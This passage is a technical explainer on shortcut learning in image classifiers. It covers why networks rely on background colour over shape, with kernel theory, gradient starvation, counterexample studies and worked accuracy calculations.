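Hermann and colleagues trained networks on 3,200 examples at a time and averaged the results over ten runs. When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the one with greater amplification. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut feature even when it was less predictive. One example network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. The pattern held when the researchers weakened or strengthened the correlation between the features.

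Deeper networks were more biased, deviating further from the optimum at an amplification ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 85%. Nonlinearity also increased the bias. At equal predictivity and a ratio of 32, networks with ReLU or tanh (a smooth S-shaped function) were more biased than otherwise identical networks with no activation function. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the effect.

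In the nesting experiment, both features had the same amplification, but the core feature passed through additional random layers. Networks relied more on the less nested feature. In a drawing, background colour is both more amplified and less nested than shape, so a drawing alone can't show how much each advantage contributes.

These networks were all fully connected, and later work suggests that the type of network matters. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) compared three types on four common image datasets with artificial shortcut features added. Vision transformers relied on these features most, followed by fully connected networks and then convolutional networks. Higher learning rates (larger steps in gradient descent) increased the reliance. The ranking is consistent with the results of Scimeca and colleagues on their diagonal dataset, where only the convolutional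 network made some use of cues other than object colour. Neither study used a plain background colour as the shortcut.

### Area, signal and noise

Before Hermann and colleagues, Wolff and Wolff tested whether the number of pixels in a feature determines how much a network relies on it (*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, 2022). They drew ten objects on black: three shapes, three textured patches and four coloured circles. Each class consisted of images with two of these objects, such as a plus sign and a square. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, then showed it images that combined objects from different classes and counted how often it chose each object's class.

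The more pixels an object had, the more often the network chose its class, and the relation was close to linear. When Wolff and Wolff swapped the sizes so that the objects with the most pixels had the fewest, the order of preference reversed. Once they had accounted for pixel count, they found no general preference for colour, shape or texture.

This is compatible with the strong preference for object colour in the diagonal dataset because the two experiments posed different problems. Wolff and Wolff's network had to detect which objects were present, and every pixel of an object helps with that. In the diagonal dataset, colour and shape belong to the same object and cover the same pixels, so they have the same pixel count but differ in pixel distance. Recolouring the 16 by 16 square changes 256 pixels and moves the image by 16d, while turning it into a circle moves the image by 6.8d. Object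 colour therefore also has an advantage over shape, though a much smaller one than background colour has.

Wolff and Wolff also identified three kinds of "noise" that reduce preference when pixel counts are held fixed. The network chose the blue circle's class less often when the circle's hue varied from image to image. Shifting its blue towards the green of another circle reduced the preference for both circles. Leaving the blue circle out of some of its class's training images had a similar effect. Their summary formula, preference = signal − noise, has no units or fitted weights, so it can't be used to predict how much hue variation would cancel out a given increase in area. It does suggest that a background in one exact shade of yellow makes a stronger shortcut feature than one whose shade varies.

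The background stayed black throughout these main experiments. Wolff and Wolff also tested a network trained on photographs, using images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. When they blanked out the textured background, the share of decided answers that followed shape rose from 21% to 66%.

Hermann and colleagues adapted the idea to their two-feature data. They drew a circle and a square at random positions in a 224 by 224 image. The circle's colour encoded the shortcut feature and the square's colour encoded the core feature, so the network did not need to tell the shapes apart. They then enlarged the circle to as much as five times its original area of 400 pixels.

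When the colours of the circle and the square predicted the label equally well, ResNet-18's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's area. At four times the area, the network was biased towards the circle even when the circle's colour predicted the label less well than the square's. Quadrupling the area only doubles the distance, because distance grows with the square root of the number of pixels. In the 64 by 64 drawing, the background has 15 times the area of the square.

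### Shrinking and greying the background in Waterbirds

Waterbirds is a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto photographs of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The shortcut feature is the scenery rather than a plain colour. Hermann and colleagues used the dataset in 2023 because they could change the background without changing the bird.

Hermann and colleagues first trained ResNet-18 on sets of 1,200 images, keeping the bird's predictivity at 99% and varying the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell on images where they conflicted. An optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. Because the background's predictivity could not fully explain how heavily the network relied on it, they concluded that the background was more available than the bird.

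They then tried to reduce that availability in several ways:

- They enlarged the bird, which left less background.
- They divided the background into blocks and blanked out between one and eight of them.
- They turned the background grey and kept the bird in colour.
- They removed fine detail from the background or covered it with noise.

Networks trained on images with larger birds, missing blocks or grey backgrounds were more accurate on conflict images. Removing fine detail and adding noise also made networks rely more on the bird. The results come from at least 500 training runs for each type of change.

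Enlarging the bird also makes it easier to recognise, so the block test is the clearest evidence about area. The grey test comes closest to measuring a background-colour shortcut. It shows that colour contributed to the use of the background, but a grey photograph of a lake still has brightness and texture, so the test doesn't isolate colour as fully as repainting a plain background would.

Hermann and colleagues found similar effects in ResNet-50, a larger network already trained on ImageNet photographs, when they retrained only its last layer. The earlier training reduced the problem somewhat.

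More recent results show that classifiers still rely on the background. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, with the background matching the bird type in 95% of training images. The model correctly classified 93% of waterbirds on water but only 47% of waterbirds on land. For landbirds, the figures were 99% on land and 76% on water.

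### The neural tangent kernel

The NTK in that title is the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how training on one image affects a network's output for another. For images x and x′, it is

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where f is the network's output and ∇f is the list of its slopes with respect to all the weights. If the kernel is large for two images, a training step on one also changes the output for the other by a lot.

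In general, the kernel changes during training. As a network becomes wider, however, it changes less and less, and in the limit of infinite width it stays fixed. Training with squared error then separates into independent parts. Each part is an *eigenfunction*, a pattern of outputs over all images that training corrects without affecting the other patterns. The error in pattern i shrinks with training time t as

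error_i(t) = e^(−ηλ_i t) × error_i(0),

where η is the learning rate and λ_i the pattern's eigenvalue. A pattern with twice the eigenvalue takes half as long to learn.

Hermann and colleagues calculated these patterns for their two-feature data in a network with one hidden layer. Without an activation function, the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs and has only one pattern with a nonzero eigenvalue. With ReLU units, an approximation of the kernel has two such patterns.

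To find out whether a network is biased towards available features, they multiplied the amplification of each feature by an adjustable factor, b_s or b_c, and calculated how closely the new prediction aligned with the old one. They defined the network's sensitivity to a feature, ζ, as a derivative of this alignment with respect to that feature's factor, evaluated where both factors are 1. A ReLU network is equally sensitive to both features in the first eight derivatives. The ninth is the first to differ:

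|ζ_s| − |ζ_c| = 5670 (a_s a_c μ_s μ_c)⁸ (a_s²μ_s² − a_c²μ_c²) / (a_s²μ_s² + a_c²μ_c²)⁹

The amplification factors appear here as a_s and a_c. Everything except the bracket with the minus sign is positive, so that bracket decides the direction. The network leans towards the shortcut feature when a_s μ_s is greater than a_c μ_c, or

a_s / a_c > μ_c / μ_s.

With a predictivity of 90% for the core feature and 85% for the shortcut feature, the threshold is 1.2816/1.0364, or about 1.24. A few other cases show how it changes:

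| Core predictivity | Shortcut predictivity | Availability ratio at which the lean changes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.24 |
| 90% | 70% | 2.44 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 1.88 |

All these thresholds are far below the ratios of 32 and 64 in the experiments with artificial lists of numbers, and below the ratio of about nine between background colour and shape in the 64 by 64 drawing. However, the formula gives only the direction of the bias. Just above the threshold, the bias might be too small to notice, and a difference that first appears in the ninth derivative gives little reason to expect a large one. The experiments at high ratios show that the bias can be large, but they don't test whether it begins at 1.24.

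The formula also has no finite threshold when the core feature predicts the label perfectly, as shape does in the circle and triangle example. In the bell-curve model, perfect predictivity requires an infinitely large μ_c, so by this formula no amount of availability would bias the network towards colour. Real networks do use colour in such data, which suggests that the model poorly describes drawings whose shape always gives the right label but is difficult to extract.

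The derivation relies on three simplifications. The network is infinitely wide, a quadratic curve replaces part of the ReLU kernel, and the spread of each class around its mean is close to zero. The last one is a problem because that spread is the only reason predictivity falls below 100%. Hermann and colleagues define predictivity with a variance of 1 but derive the threshold for a variance approaching zero, where both features would predict the label almost perfectly.

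They checked the simplifications by training kernel models on 50 examples, using both the exact ReLU kernel and the quadratic one, and found the same pattern as in the theory. The check used a standard deviation of 0.01 and means of at least 0.1, so even the weaker feature's mean was ten standard deviations from zero. The check supports the quadratic approximation but doesn't test a trade-off between features that are right 90% and 85% of the time.

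### Whether linear networks have the bias

A linear network has layers but no activation function, so its output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Hermann and colleagues proved that such a network has no availability bias under their definition, and they found little of it in experiments. Lim and colleagues nevertheless derived shortcut learning in linear networks, using the same kind of kernel.

Their data consist of clusters of images. Most belong to large clusters in which the shortcut feature matches the label, and the rest belong to small clusters of conflict images. The eigenvalues of the linear kernel are

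λ_i = V + a_i,

where V is the average variance within the clusters and a_i measures how strongly the cluster means extend in direction i, weighted by cluster size. This a_i has nothing to do with the amplification factors above. Directions towards large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. If two clusters with different labels have almost the same mean, the direction that separates them has a small eigenvalue and takes longer.

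Drawings on plain backgrounds are an example of this, because a circle on yellow is much closer to a square on yellow than to a circle on blue. Suppose the 64 by 64 images have a match rate of 95%, the objects stay in the centre, and nothing else varies. If we treat the changes in colour and shape as perpendicular, the largest eigenvalue is about 450 times the second. Its direction is almost purely background colour, but the network must use the second direction to classify conflict images correctly.

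A slow start need not affect the final result, so Lim and colleagues also calculated the weights after training with squared error has finished. If the cluster means are at right angles to one another, the size of the weight for cluster k is

w_k = π_k m_k / (V + π_k m_k²),

where π_k is the cluster's share of the images and m_k the length of its mean. Take two matched clusters with 47.5% of the images each, two conflict clusters with 2.5% each, and means of length 1. If V is 0.1, the weights are about 0.83 for the matched clusters and 0.20 for the conflict clusters. If V is 0.0001, all four weights are within half a percent of 1.

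The two results are compatible because the theorem of Hermann and colleagues defines bias as a change in the form of the prediction when availability changes. In their analysis, a linear network has only one pattern, so rescaling a feature can change the size of the prediction but not its form. The alignment therefore stays the same whatever the data. That pattern still gives each hidden number z a weight of a²μ, which favours the more available feature.

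Hermann and colleagues define bias in their experiments as reliance beyond the optimal classifier's. In Lim and colleagues' work, the final weights describe the linear function with the lowest squared error. With two classes, this function points in the same direction as the optimal classifier, so what Lim and colleagues count as shortcut learning after training would count as zero bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments. The effect Lim and colleagues report also disappears as the variance within clusters approaches zero, the condition under which Hermann and colleagues proved their theorem.

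A linear network can depend heavily on background colour in drawings without being "biased". If objects appear at random positions, a weighted sum of pixels can barely use shape, so the best linear rule has to use colour. The optimal classifier in the artificial data never had this problem because the core feature was directly available in the input.

Some researchers blame shortcut learning on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, because it keeps falling as a network's outputs for correctly classified images grow. Lim and colleagues also tested this explanation, by adding a penalty on large outputs. They proved that, in a linear network, a strong enough penalty gives the same balance of features as squared error, which still favours the large clusters. In their experiments with Coloured MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose colour usually matches the label, a two-layer ReLU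 network reached about 92% accuracy with each loss when colour no longer helped. The same digits without the colour cue gave over 98%.

They measured availability in nonlinear networks by how closely a set of labels aligns with the patterns that have large eigenvalues. When the shortcut feature was a patch in one corner of images of handwritten digits, availability rose as the patch grew from one pixel to 7 by 7 pixels. This agrees with the results on area, though the patch is neither a background nor a colour.

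The availability measure failed in one of Lim and colleagues' tests. They made the birds in Waterbirds 40% smaller and trained a ResNet-18 without pretraining it on photographs. The network's final predictions followed the background more closely than the birds, even though the background had the lower measured availability. They found that the network had first learned to label every image a landbird, the more common class, and that this early shortcut had distorted the measurement.

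### How much of the pixel variance is colour

The kernel accounts suggest quickly checking a dataset before training by calculating how much of the variation between images comes from each cue. Li, Gai and Zhang did this for a version of Coloured MNIST in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (May 2026). The label was whether a digit was below 5. The digits, not the background, were red or green, and the colour matched the label 90% of the time.

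Colour accounted for 25.43% of the pixel variance. This is the share of the images' total squared distance from the average image that came from the difference between the average red image and the average green one. The same calculation for the two groups of digits gave 16.61%.

The second figure makes digit shape look more important than it is. Low digits are mostly one colour and high digits mostly the other, so the average images of the two groups differ in colour as well as shape. With a match rate of 90%, the colour difference between the digit groups is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times that between the colour groups. Colour alone would therefore give the digit groups 0.8² × 25.43%, or about 16.3%. If colour and shape have perpendicular effects on the pixels, the separate contributions calculated from the two published figures are about 25.1% for colour and 0.6% for the digit group.

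Li and colleagues connect the variance to learning by comparing the main directions of variation in the images with those of the kernel. They prove a bound on the angle between the two sets of directions, but it is loose when many images resemble one another, as drawings on plain backgrounds do. Their experiment gives more direct evidence. The two largest directions of variation mainly separated red from green, both in the images and in the network's gradients before training.

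A plain background would account for a much larger share of the variance than the colour of a digit. In the 64 by 64 drawings, background colour accounts for about 79% of the pixel variance if the two background colours are equally common, colour is unrelated to shape, the object's position is random, and the two background colours and the object's colour are all the same distance apart. Most of the rest comes from the object's position. The share due to shape is close to zero because the average image with a square and the average image with a circle are almost identical.

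## How training order and rare counterexamples fix the choice

A plain background accounts for so much of the pixel variance that a network usually learns its colour before shape. Whether the network then learns shape depends on how much error remains once it can use colour, and on the training images in which colour indicates the wrong class.

### How one cue removes the gradient for another

The cross-entropy loss is L = −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. With two classes, p depends only on the margin m, the score of the correct class minus the score of the other:

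p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and ∂L/∂m = −(1 − p)

The factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, scales an image's effect on every weight. It is 0.5 when p is 0.5, 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. The factor is the same whichever cue produced that probability, so an image that the network already classifies correctly and confidently by colour contributes little to learning shape.

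Suppose each drawing consists of only two numbers. The shape value is +1 for a circle and −1 for a triangle, and the colour value is +9 for yellow and −9 for blue. This 9-to-1 ratio roughly matches the ratio of distances in the 64 by 64 drawing. The network gives each number a weight, starting from zero. At a match rate of 100%, every update raises the colour weight nine times as much as the shape weight. When the network reaches 99% confidence, the margin is about 4.6, of which colour supplies 4.54 and shape 0.06. Without colour, shape would have to supply all 4.6 to reach the same confidence. A circle on blue therefore has a margin of 0.06 − 4.54 = −4.48, so the network classifies it as a triangle with about 99% confidence.

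Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, called this effect *gradient starvation*. They studied classes in which every image has one feature and only some images have another, and showed that the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a formal definition. If s_i is the strength of feature i and z_j* is the trained network's response to feature j, then feature i starves feature j when

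dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0.

When two features of unequal strength occur in the same images, strengthening one leaves the network less responsive to the other. The proof of this result assumes an extremely wide network and two classes. Its "features" are mathematical directions in the network's gradients, which need not correspond to colour and shape.

They also tested the idea on Coloured MNIST, where the shortcut is the digit's colour. Colour matched the label in 80 or 90% of the training images and in 10% of the test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy. When the researchers replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming too confident, accuracy rose to 68.4%. A network trained on grey digits scored 73.0%. On images with colour but no digit, the ordinary network and the one with the output penalty both still followed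 the colour, but only the ordinary one was completely confident. The output penalty had apparently left the colour rule in place and let the network learn shape as well.

The experiment is weaker evidence about drawn shapes than it appears from these figures. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, and colour was the better cue in training. They also used the test images to choose the penalty's strength. In the linear networks that Lim and colleagues studied, a penalty of this kind did not remove the preference for large clusters.

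### What conflict images add, and two reasons it may not be enough

Conflict images prevent the gradient for shape from disappearing. If a network trained on the 1,000 circles and triangles with a 95% match rate has so far learned only colour, its colour weight stops growing at 95% confidence. At that point, the upward effect of the matched images (950 × 0.05 = 47.5) equals the downward effect of the conflict images (50 × 0.95 = 47.5). Both groups change the shape weight in the same direction, so their effects on it add up to 95, with each conflict image contributing 19 times as much as a matched one. At a match rate of 100%, the total would shrink towards zero.

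This suggests that the network should eventually rely on shape, since only shape matches the label in every image. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why networks often still rely on the shortcut feature, and found two causes, which they called statistical and geometric skews.

A *statistical skew* is an imbalance between the numbers of matched and conflict images. To separate its effect from that of availability, let shape and colour each be +1 or −1. With match rate p, the first update raises the colour weight by p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, times as much as the shape weight. At a match rate of 95%, the colour weight rises 0.9 times as much as the shape weight.

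Later updates correct this very slowly, because gradients shrink as the network becomes confident. The exponential loss e^(−m) behaves much like cross-entropy at large margins and is easier to solve. Under it, the colour weight settles at ½ ln[p/(1 − p)], or about 1.47, while the shape weight grows with the logarithm of training time. The shape weight therefore takes roughly 1,600 times as long to reach ten times the colour weight as it does to reach five times. The network labels all four combinations correctly well before then, but the remaining colour weight can still cause errors on an image with a stronger colour or a less distinct shape.

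Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect by training networks on handwritten digits with an extra colour channel that was either fully on or fully off. The channel resembles a plain background colour, except that it also covers the digit. One training set contained every digit once with the channel on and once with it off. The other added copies of the matched images until they outnumbered the conflict images ten to one. The copies contained no new information, yet the network trained with them relied more on the extra channel.

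A *geometric skew* arises when some shapes are harder to recognise than others. Suppose a clear circle has a shape value of 1 and a badly drawn one has 0.2, while the corresponding triangles have −1 and −0.2. Colour is again +1 or −1. Some of the 950 matched images are badly drawn, but all 50 conflict images are clear. With enough training, gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the direction of the smallest weights that give every training image a margin of at least 1.

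Using shape alone, the classifier needs a shape weight of 5, because 0.2 × 5 = 1. If it also uses colour, the two weights need only satisfy

0.2w_shape + w_colour = 1 for badly drawn matched images,

w_shape − w_colour = 1 for clear conflict images.

The solution is a shape weight of 1.67 and a colour weight of 0.67, with a combined length of about 1.8. Training therefore favours the mixture, which labels all 1,000 images correctly. But a badly drawn circle on blue has a margin of 0.2 × 1.67 − 0.67 = −0.33, so the classifier labels it a triangle. The same happens to any conflict image with a shape value below 0.4.

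On real digits, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to separate the classes by shape grew as they added training images. They suspect that larger sets contain more hard cases. If so, separating a small group of conflict images by shape would take smaller weights than separating the full dataset, and this difference creates the skew. In drawings, varying the size, position and rotation of the shapes could have the same effect. For instance, if all the circles on blue were large, a classifier could use shape for large circles and colour for small ones.

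### Memorising the exceptions

A network can also fit conflict images without learning anything about shape in general. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) showed this with artificial data. Each example had a core feature that always matched the label, a shortcut feature that was five times as strong as the core feature but matched the label only 90% of the time, and a list of random numbers unique to that example.

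When the random numbers were close to zero, the network first learned the shortcut feature and later switched to the core feature, because only the core feature predicted the exceptions correctly. It then classified new conflict examples correctly. When the random numbers were larger, the network used them to identify each exception. Its training loss still reached zero, which left no gradient for learning the core feature, and it failed on new conflict examples. The proportion of counterexamples was the same in both cases.

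Bayat and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers as the number of training examples grows. If each example contains enough random numbers and the shortcut feature is strong enough, the classifier labels every training example correctly but labels new examples by the shortcut feature alone.

A network cannot memorise individual drawings that differ only in shape and background colour, because all circles on blue are identical. Random positions, sizes or pixel noise make each image distinguishable. Each drawing contains 12,288 numbers, far more than the 1,000 drawings in the dataset, so if the noise is independent, even a weighted sum of pixels can fit any set of labels. Variation meant to make a dataset more realistic can therefore also make its 50 exceptions easier to memorise.

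*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found signs of memorisation in a larger network, a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, where the shortcut feature is photographed scenery.

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
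| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

The gap between training and test accuracy was about 12 percentage points for the two conflict groups and below 1.5 points for the matched groups. Switching off up to three of the network's channels (the outputs of individual filters) changed training accuracy by as much as 12 points on a conflict group but by at most about 2 on a matched group. You et al. conclude that a few channels store the exceptions. But memorisation can explain only part of the failure, because this network misclassified about half of the landbirds on water even in training.

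### How many counterexamples are enough

Biased MNIST is one of the few datasets whose shortcut feature is a plain background colour. In *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, Bahng and colleagues (2019) gave each of the ten digits its own background colour and trained a small convolutional network at four match rates. The dataset has 60,000 images, according to *Mining bias-target Alignment from Voronoi Cells* (2023), so the approximate number of images with a conflicting background can be calculated from the match rate.

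| Match rate | Conflict images | Accuracy with random background colours | Estimated accuracy on conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 60 | 10.4% | 0.4% |
| 99.7% | 180 | 33.4% | 26% |
| 99.5% | 300 | 72.1% | 69% |
| 99.0% | 600 | 89.1% | 88% |

The last column assumes that the network correctly classified the 10% of test images whose colours matched by chance. The network's in-distribution accuracy was 100% at all four match rates, so an ordinary test would have shown no difference between them.

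These 2019 results show a steep change, but they don't show whether the number of conflict images or their share caused it, because the dataset was always the same size. The two explanations give opposite predictions for the 1,000 circles and triangles, which include fewer conflict images (50) than the worst row of the table but a larger share than the best row. Having two classes instead of ten also makes a difference, because 60 conflict images can't cover all 90 possible mismatches between digit and colour.

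The diversity of the counterexamples matters too. In 2021, Eulig and colleagues trained networks on 43,740 images with three classes per task, using the hue of a digit on a grey background as one of the shortcut features. Without counterexamples, ResNet-18 never identified the shape correctly when the hue conflicted with it. When 5% of the images broke the link between shape and hue, its accuracy on such images rose to 98%. But that 5% was about 2,200 images, and they covered every combination of shape and hue.

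Eulig and colleagues also added counterexamples from only some combinations and tested the networks on the combinations still missing. With hue as the shortcut feature, ResNet-18 trained to name the digit's size scored 1% with no added combinations, 19% with one, 42% with two and 53% with three. If all six combinations were equally common in the last case, half of the training images were conflict images, compared with 5% in the other experiment.

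In another test, two of the shapes each appeared in the same two hues, while the third always appeared in a hue of its own. The network learned that hue was irrelevant to the first two shapes, but this improved its accuracy on the third shape in other hues by only 2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A network trained on circles and triangles on many backgrounds but squares only on green will therefore probably keep using green to identify squares.

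The kind of exception in the training set matters as well. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with a coloured patch added to the corner of a varying share of the dog pictures and to no other class. As that share rose, the network quickly began to label ships with the patch as dogs, but it continued to recognise dogs without the patch until nearly all the training dogs had one. The network had to learn what dogs look like to classify the ones without a patch, but no training image showed that a patch could appear on something else. By analogy, correcting the rule that yellow means circle requires adding triangles on yellow rather than circles on blue.

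Evidence on dataset size is thin. Lim and colleagues found that a shortcut feature became more available as its correlation with the label rose, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives theoretically that a frequent, strong shortcut feature dominates early learning. Neither result establishes how many images are enough. Marty and colleagues observed a shift from colour to shape with larger training sets, but they studied the colour of digits. For plain backgrounds, the experiments described here do not show whether 50 conflict images in 1,000 have the same effect as 500 in 10,000.

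### Making a texture unreliable early in training

If a network tends to keep the cue it learns first, making the shortcut feature less predictive at the start of training should make the network more likely to use shape. Park and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with their four shapes and four textures, using texture rather than colour as the shortcut.

With ordinary training, the small convolutional network had an accuracy of 5.6% on conflict images. Starting with random textures raised this to 81.2%, while in-distribution accuracy fell only from 89.4% to 87.7%. The share of conflict images the network classified by texture fell from 87.9% to 10.2%.

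After ordinary training, a small vision transformer scored 100% on in-distribution images but 3.8% on conflict images. When training began with a mixture of simplified images that emphasised the shapes' structure, its accuracy on conflict images rose to 64.3% and its texture-based answers fell from 93.7% to 12.8%.

Blurring or otherwise degrading the images did not have the same effect as randomising the textures. If every circle has stripes, the match rate is still 100% after blurring, and the stripes identify every circle as long as the network can tell them from the other textures. Blurring may also damage the shape more than the texture. Randomising the textures leaves them clearly visible but removes the information they carry about the label.

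Park and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 photographs with a texture laid over the whole image. They kept the weights of pretrained networks fixed and fitted only a simple classifier to their outputs. For one vision transformer, a match rate of 50% gave almost the same in-distribution accuracy (89.4%) as a degraded texture with a match rate of 100% (89.1%). On conflict images, the classifier scored 72.5% with the lower match rate and 3.7% with the degraded texture. Blurring would probably be even less useful with a plain background, because it rounds a triangle's corners but leaves a yellow background yellow.

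The benefit of training first without the shortcut can disappear quickly. Park and colleagues also trained whole networks on the CIFAR-10 images, first with the texture match rate at chance (10%) and then with a highly predictive texture. Accuracy on conflict images fell from 30.5% after the first stage to 4.7% after one epoch of the second stage and to zero after 48 epochs.

Gradient starvation may explain why the drawn shapes gave a better result. A network that already classifies images confidently by shape has little error left to make it learn texture. On CIFAR-10, the networks still misclassified most conflict images when the second stage began, so the gradients were large and texture could reduce the error quickly. Park and colleagues did not test this explanation. They recommend keeping the shortcut feature unreliable throughout training.

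### Learning rate and network design

Researchers disagree about the effect of the learning rate. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, high learning rates and longer training both increased reliance on the shortcut, a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels whose position gave the class of every training image. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that high learning rates had the opposite effect for several cues, including the colour of digits and the position of stars and moons. Their networks relied more on the core feature as the learning rate increased, up to the point where training became unstable.

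The difference could come from conflict images. The patch dataset had none, whereas Barsbey and colleagues used between 2.5 and 10%. They argue that a high learning rate makes a network's scores grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in its wrong answers to conflict images. If a network follows colour with a margin of m on matched images and −m on conflict images, each conflict image has e^m times the effect of a matched one. At m = 3 that is about 20 times, so 50 conflict images have roughly the same total effect as 950 matched ones. At m = 6 it is about 403 times, so the same 50 images outweigh the matched ones by 21 to 1 and force a large correction.

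Across datasets, the peak share of the training loss that came from conflict images closely tracked the network's final accuracy on balanced test sets. This supports the explanation but does not prove it. If the explanation is right, raising the learning rate should help with the circles and triangles at a match rate of 95% but not at 100%. Training on the same drawings at both match rates would test this directly.

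The evidence on network design is also mixed. Vision transformers may have relied on the white patch more than convolutional networks did because its position is an unusually easy cue for them. They usually receive the location of each image patch as an explicit input, called a positional encoding. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026) reports that transformers without this input came much closer to convolutional networks. But it also describes the same transformers as ignoring the real image features almost entirely, so this result needs replication.

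When texture is the shortcut feature, the ranking of architectures can reverse. Park and colleagues trained two small networks on handwritten digits whose textures always matched the label. The convolutional network scored 3.2% on conflict images, while a network that compares image patches, as a transformer does, scored 48.0%. On their four drawn shapes, a convolutional network and a transformer both failed almost completely after ordinary training.

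## What happens to accuracy when the background colours change

When the pairings of shape and background colour change, how much accuracy a network loses depends on how heavily it relies on colour and how the tester changes the backgrounds. Researchers call all tests with changed backgrounds out-of-distribution, although these tests measure different things.

### Four kinds of colour change

For the circles on yellow and triangles on blue, a tester could change the backgrounds in any of these ways:

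| Test | What the tester does | Accuracy of the pure colour rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled colours | Gives each image yellow or blue at random | 50% |
| Reversed colours | Puts 95% of circles on blue and 95% of triangles on yellow | 5% |
| New colours | Uses colours absent from training, such as purple | Depends on how the network responds to purple |
| Background removed | Replaces every background with black, grey or white | Depends on the replacement |

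Shuffled and reversed tests use only colours seen in training, so a drop in accuracy must come from the new pairings of colour and label. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) distinguishes breaking a spurious correlation, which changes the probability of each label given the colour, from introducing an unseen colour, which changes how common each colour is.

A purple background removes the network's shortcut and also gives its filters input unlike anything in training. Even a network that uses only shape might make mistakes on purple if its filters learned to find edges against yellow and blue. A control network trained with yellow and blue assigned to shapes at random would help to separate the two effects. It would have no colour shortcut to lose, so any drop in its accuracy on purple must come from the unfamiliar background.

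New colours can also make a network look better than it is. In the two-number example of gradient starvation, colour supplied 4.54 of the margin on a matched image and shape only 0.06. On a grey exactly halfway between the two colours, colour would contribute nothing, so shape's 0.06 would decide every answer. The network would score 100% on grey, with about 51.5% confidence, but 50% on shuffled colours. On orange, which is close to yellow, it would probably call almost everything a circle.

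Removing the background has the same problem, because the image always has some colour behind the shape. A black or grey background is another new colour unless it occurred in training.

The reversed test is standard for Coloured MNIST, where the digit is usually coloured rather than the background. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) describes a version in which a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, as in the gradient starvation experiment, and colour matches the label in 90% of training images and 10% of test images. A classifier that uses only colour therefore falls from 90% accuracy to 10%, while one that recognises every digit and ignores colour scores 75% on both sets. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) also reports that ordinarily trained networks fail when the correlation reverses. A score far below 50% is easier to interpret than one near 50%, which could result from guessing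 or damaged images.

A network can fail when background colours change even if it must have learned something about shape. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network trained on images of the digit 0 on a red background and the digits 1 to 9 on blue. Colour could identify the 0, but the network needed shape to tell the other nine apart. When all ten digits were on red, its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. Labelling every image 0 would give about that score, but other patterns of error could too.

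Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, compared the effects of broken correlations and unseen values on many training methods. One of their datasets was a coloured version of dSprites in which they varied background colour, object colour or size. When they correlated one of these properties with shape, only about 11 of the 1,091 training images broke the correlation. The test images contained every combination of that property and shape equally often.

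On average, a correlation reduced accuracy more than missing values did. Adding missing values of a second property to a correlation made almost no difference. These averages combine background colour with the other properties and with photographs of faces, so they don't show the effect of background colour alone.

### Calculating the loss

Suppose a network with two classes is right whenever colour and shape agree. On conflict images, it follows colour in a fraction r of cases and shape in the rest. If the test set has match rate q, the matched images add q to the accuracy and the conflict images add (1 − q)(1 − r). The total is

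accuracy = q + (1 − q)(1 − r) = 1 − r(1 − q).

| Share of conflict images classified by colour (r) | q = 0.95 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.05 | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 95% | 90.5% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 75% | 52.5% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 95.5% | 55% | 14.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 95% | 50% | 5% | 0% |

Raising r from 0.1 to 0.9 costs only 4 percentage points at a match rate of 95%, but 80 points when every image is a conflict image. Accuracy is a straight line in q with slope r, so two tests with different match rates are enough to estimate r:

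r = (accuracy₁ − accuracy₂) / (q₁ − q₂).

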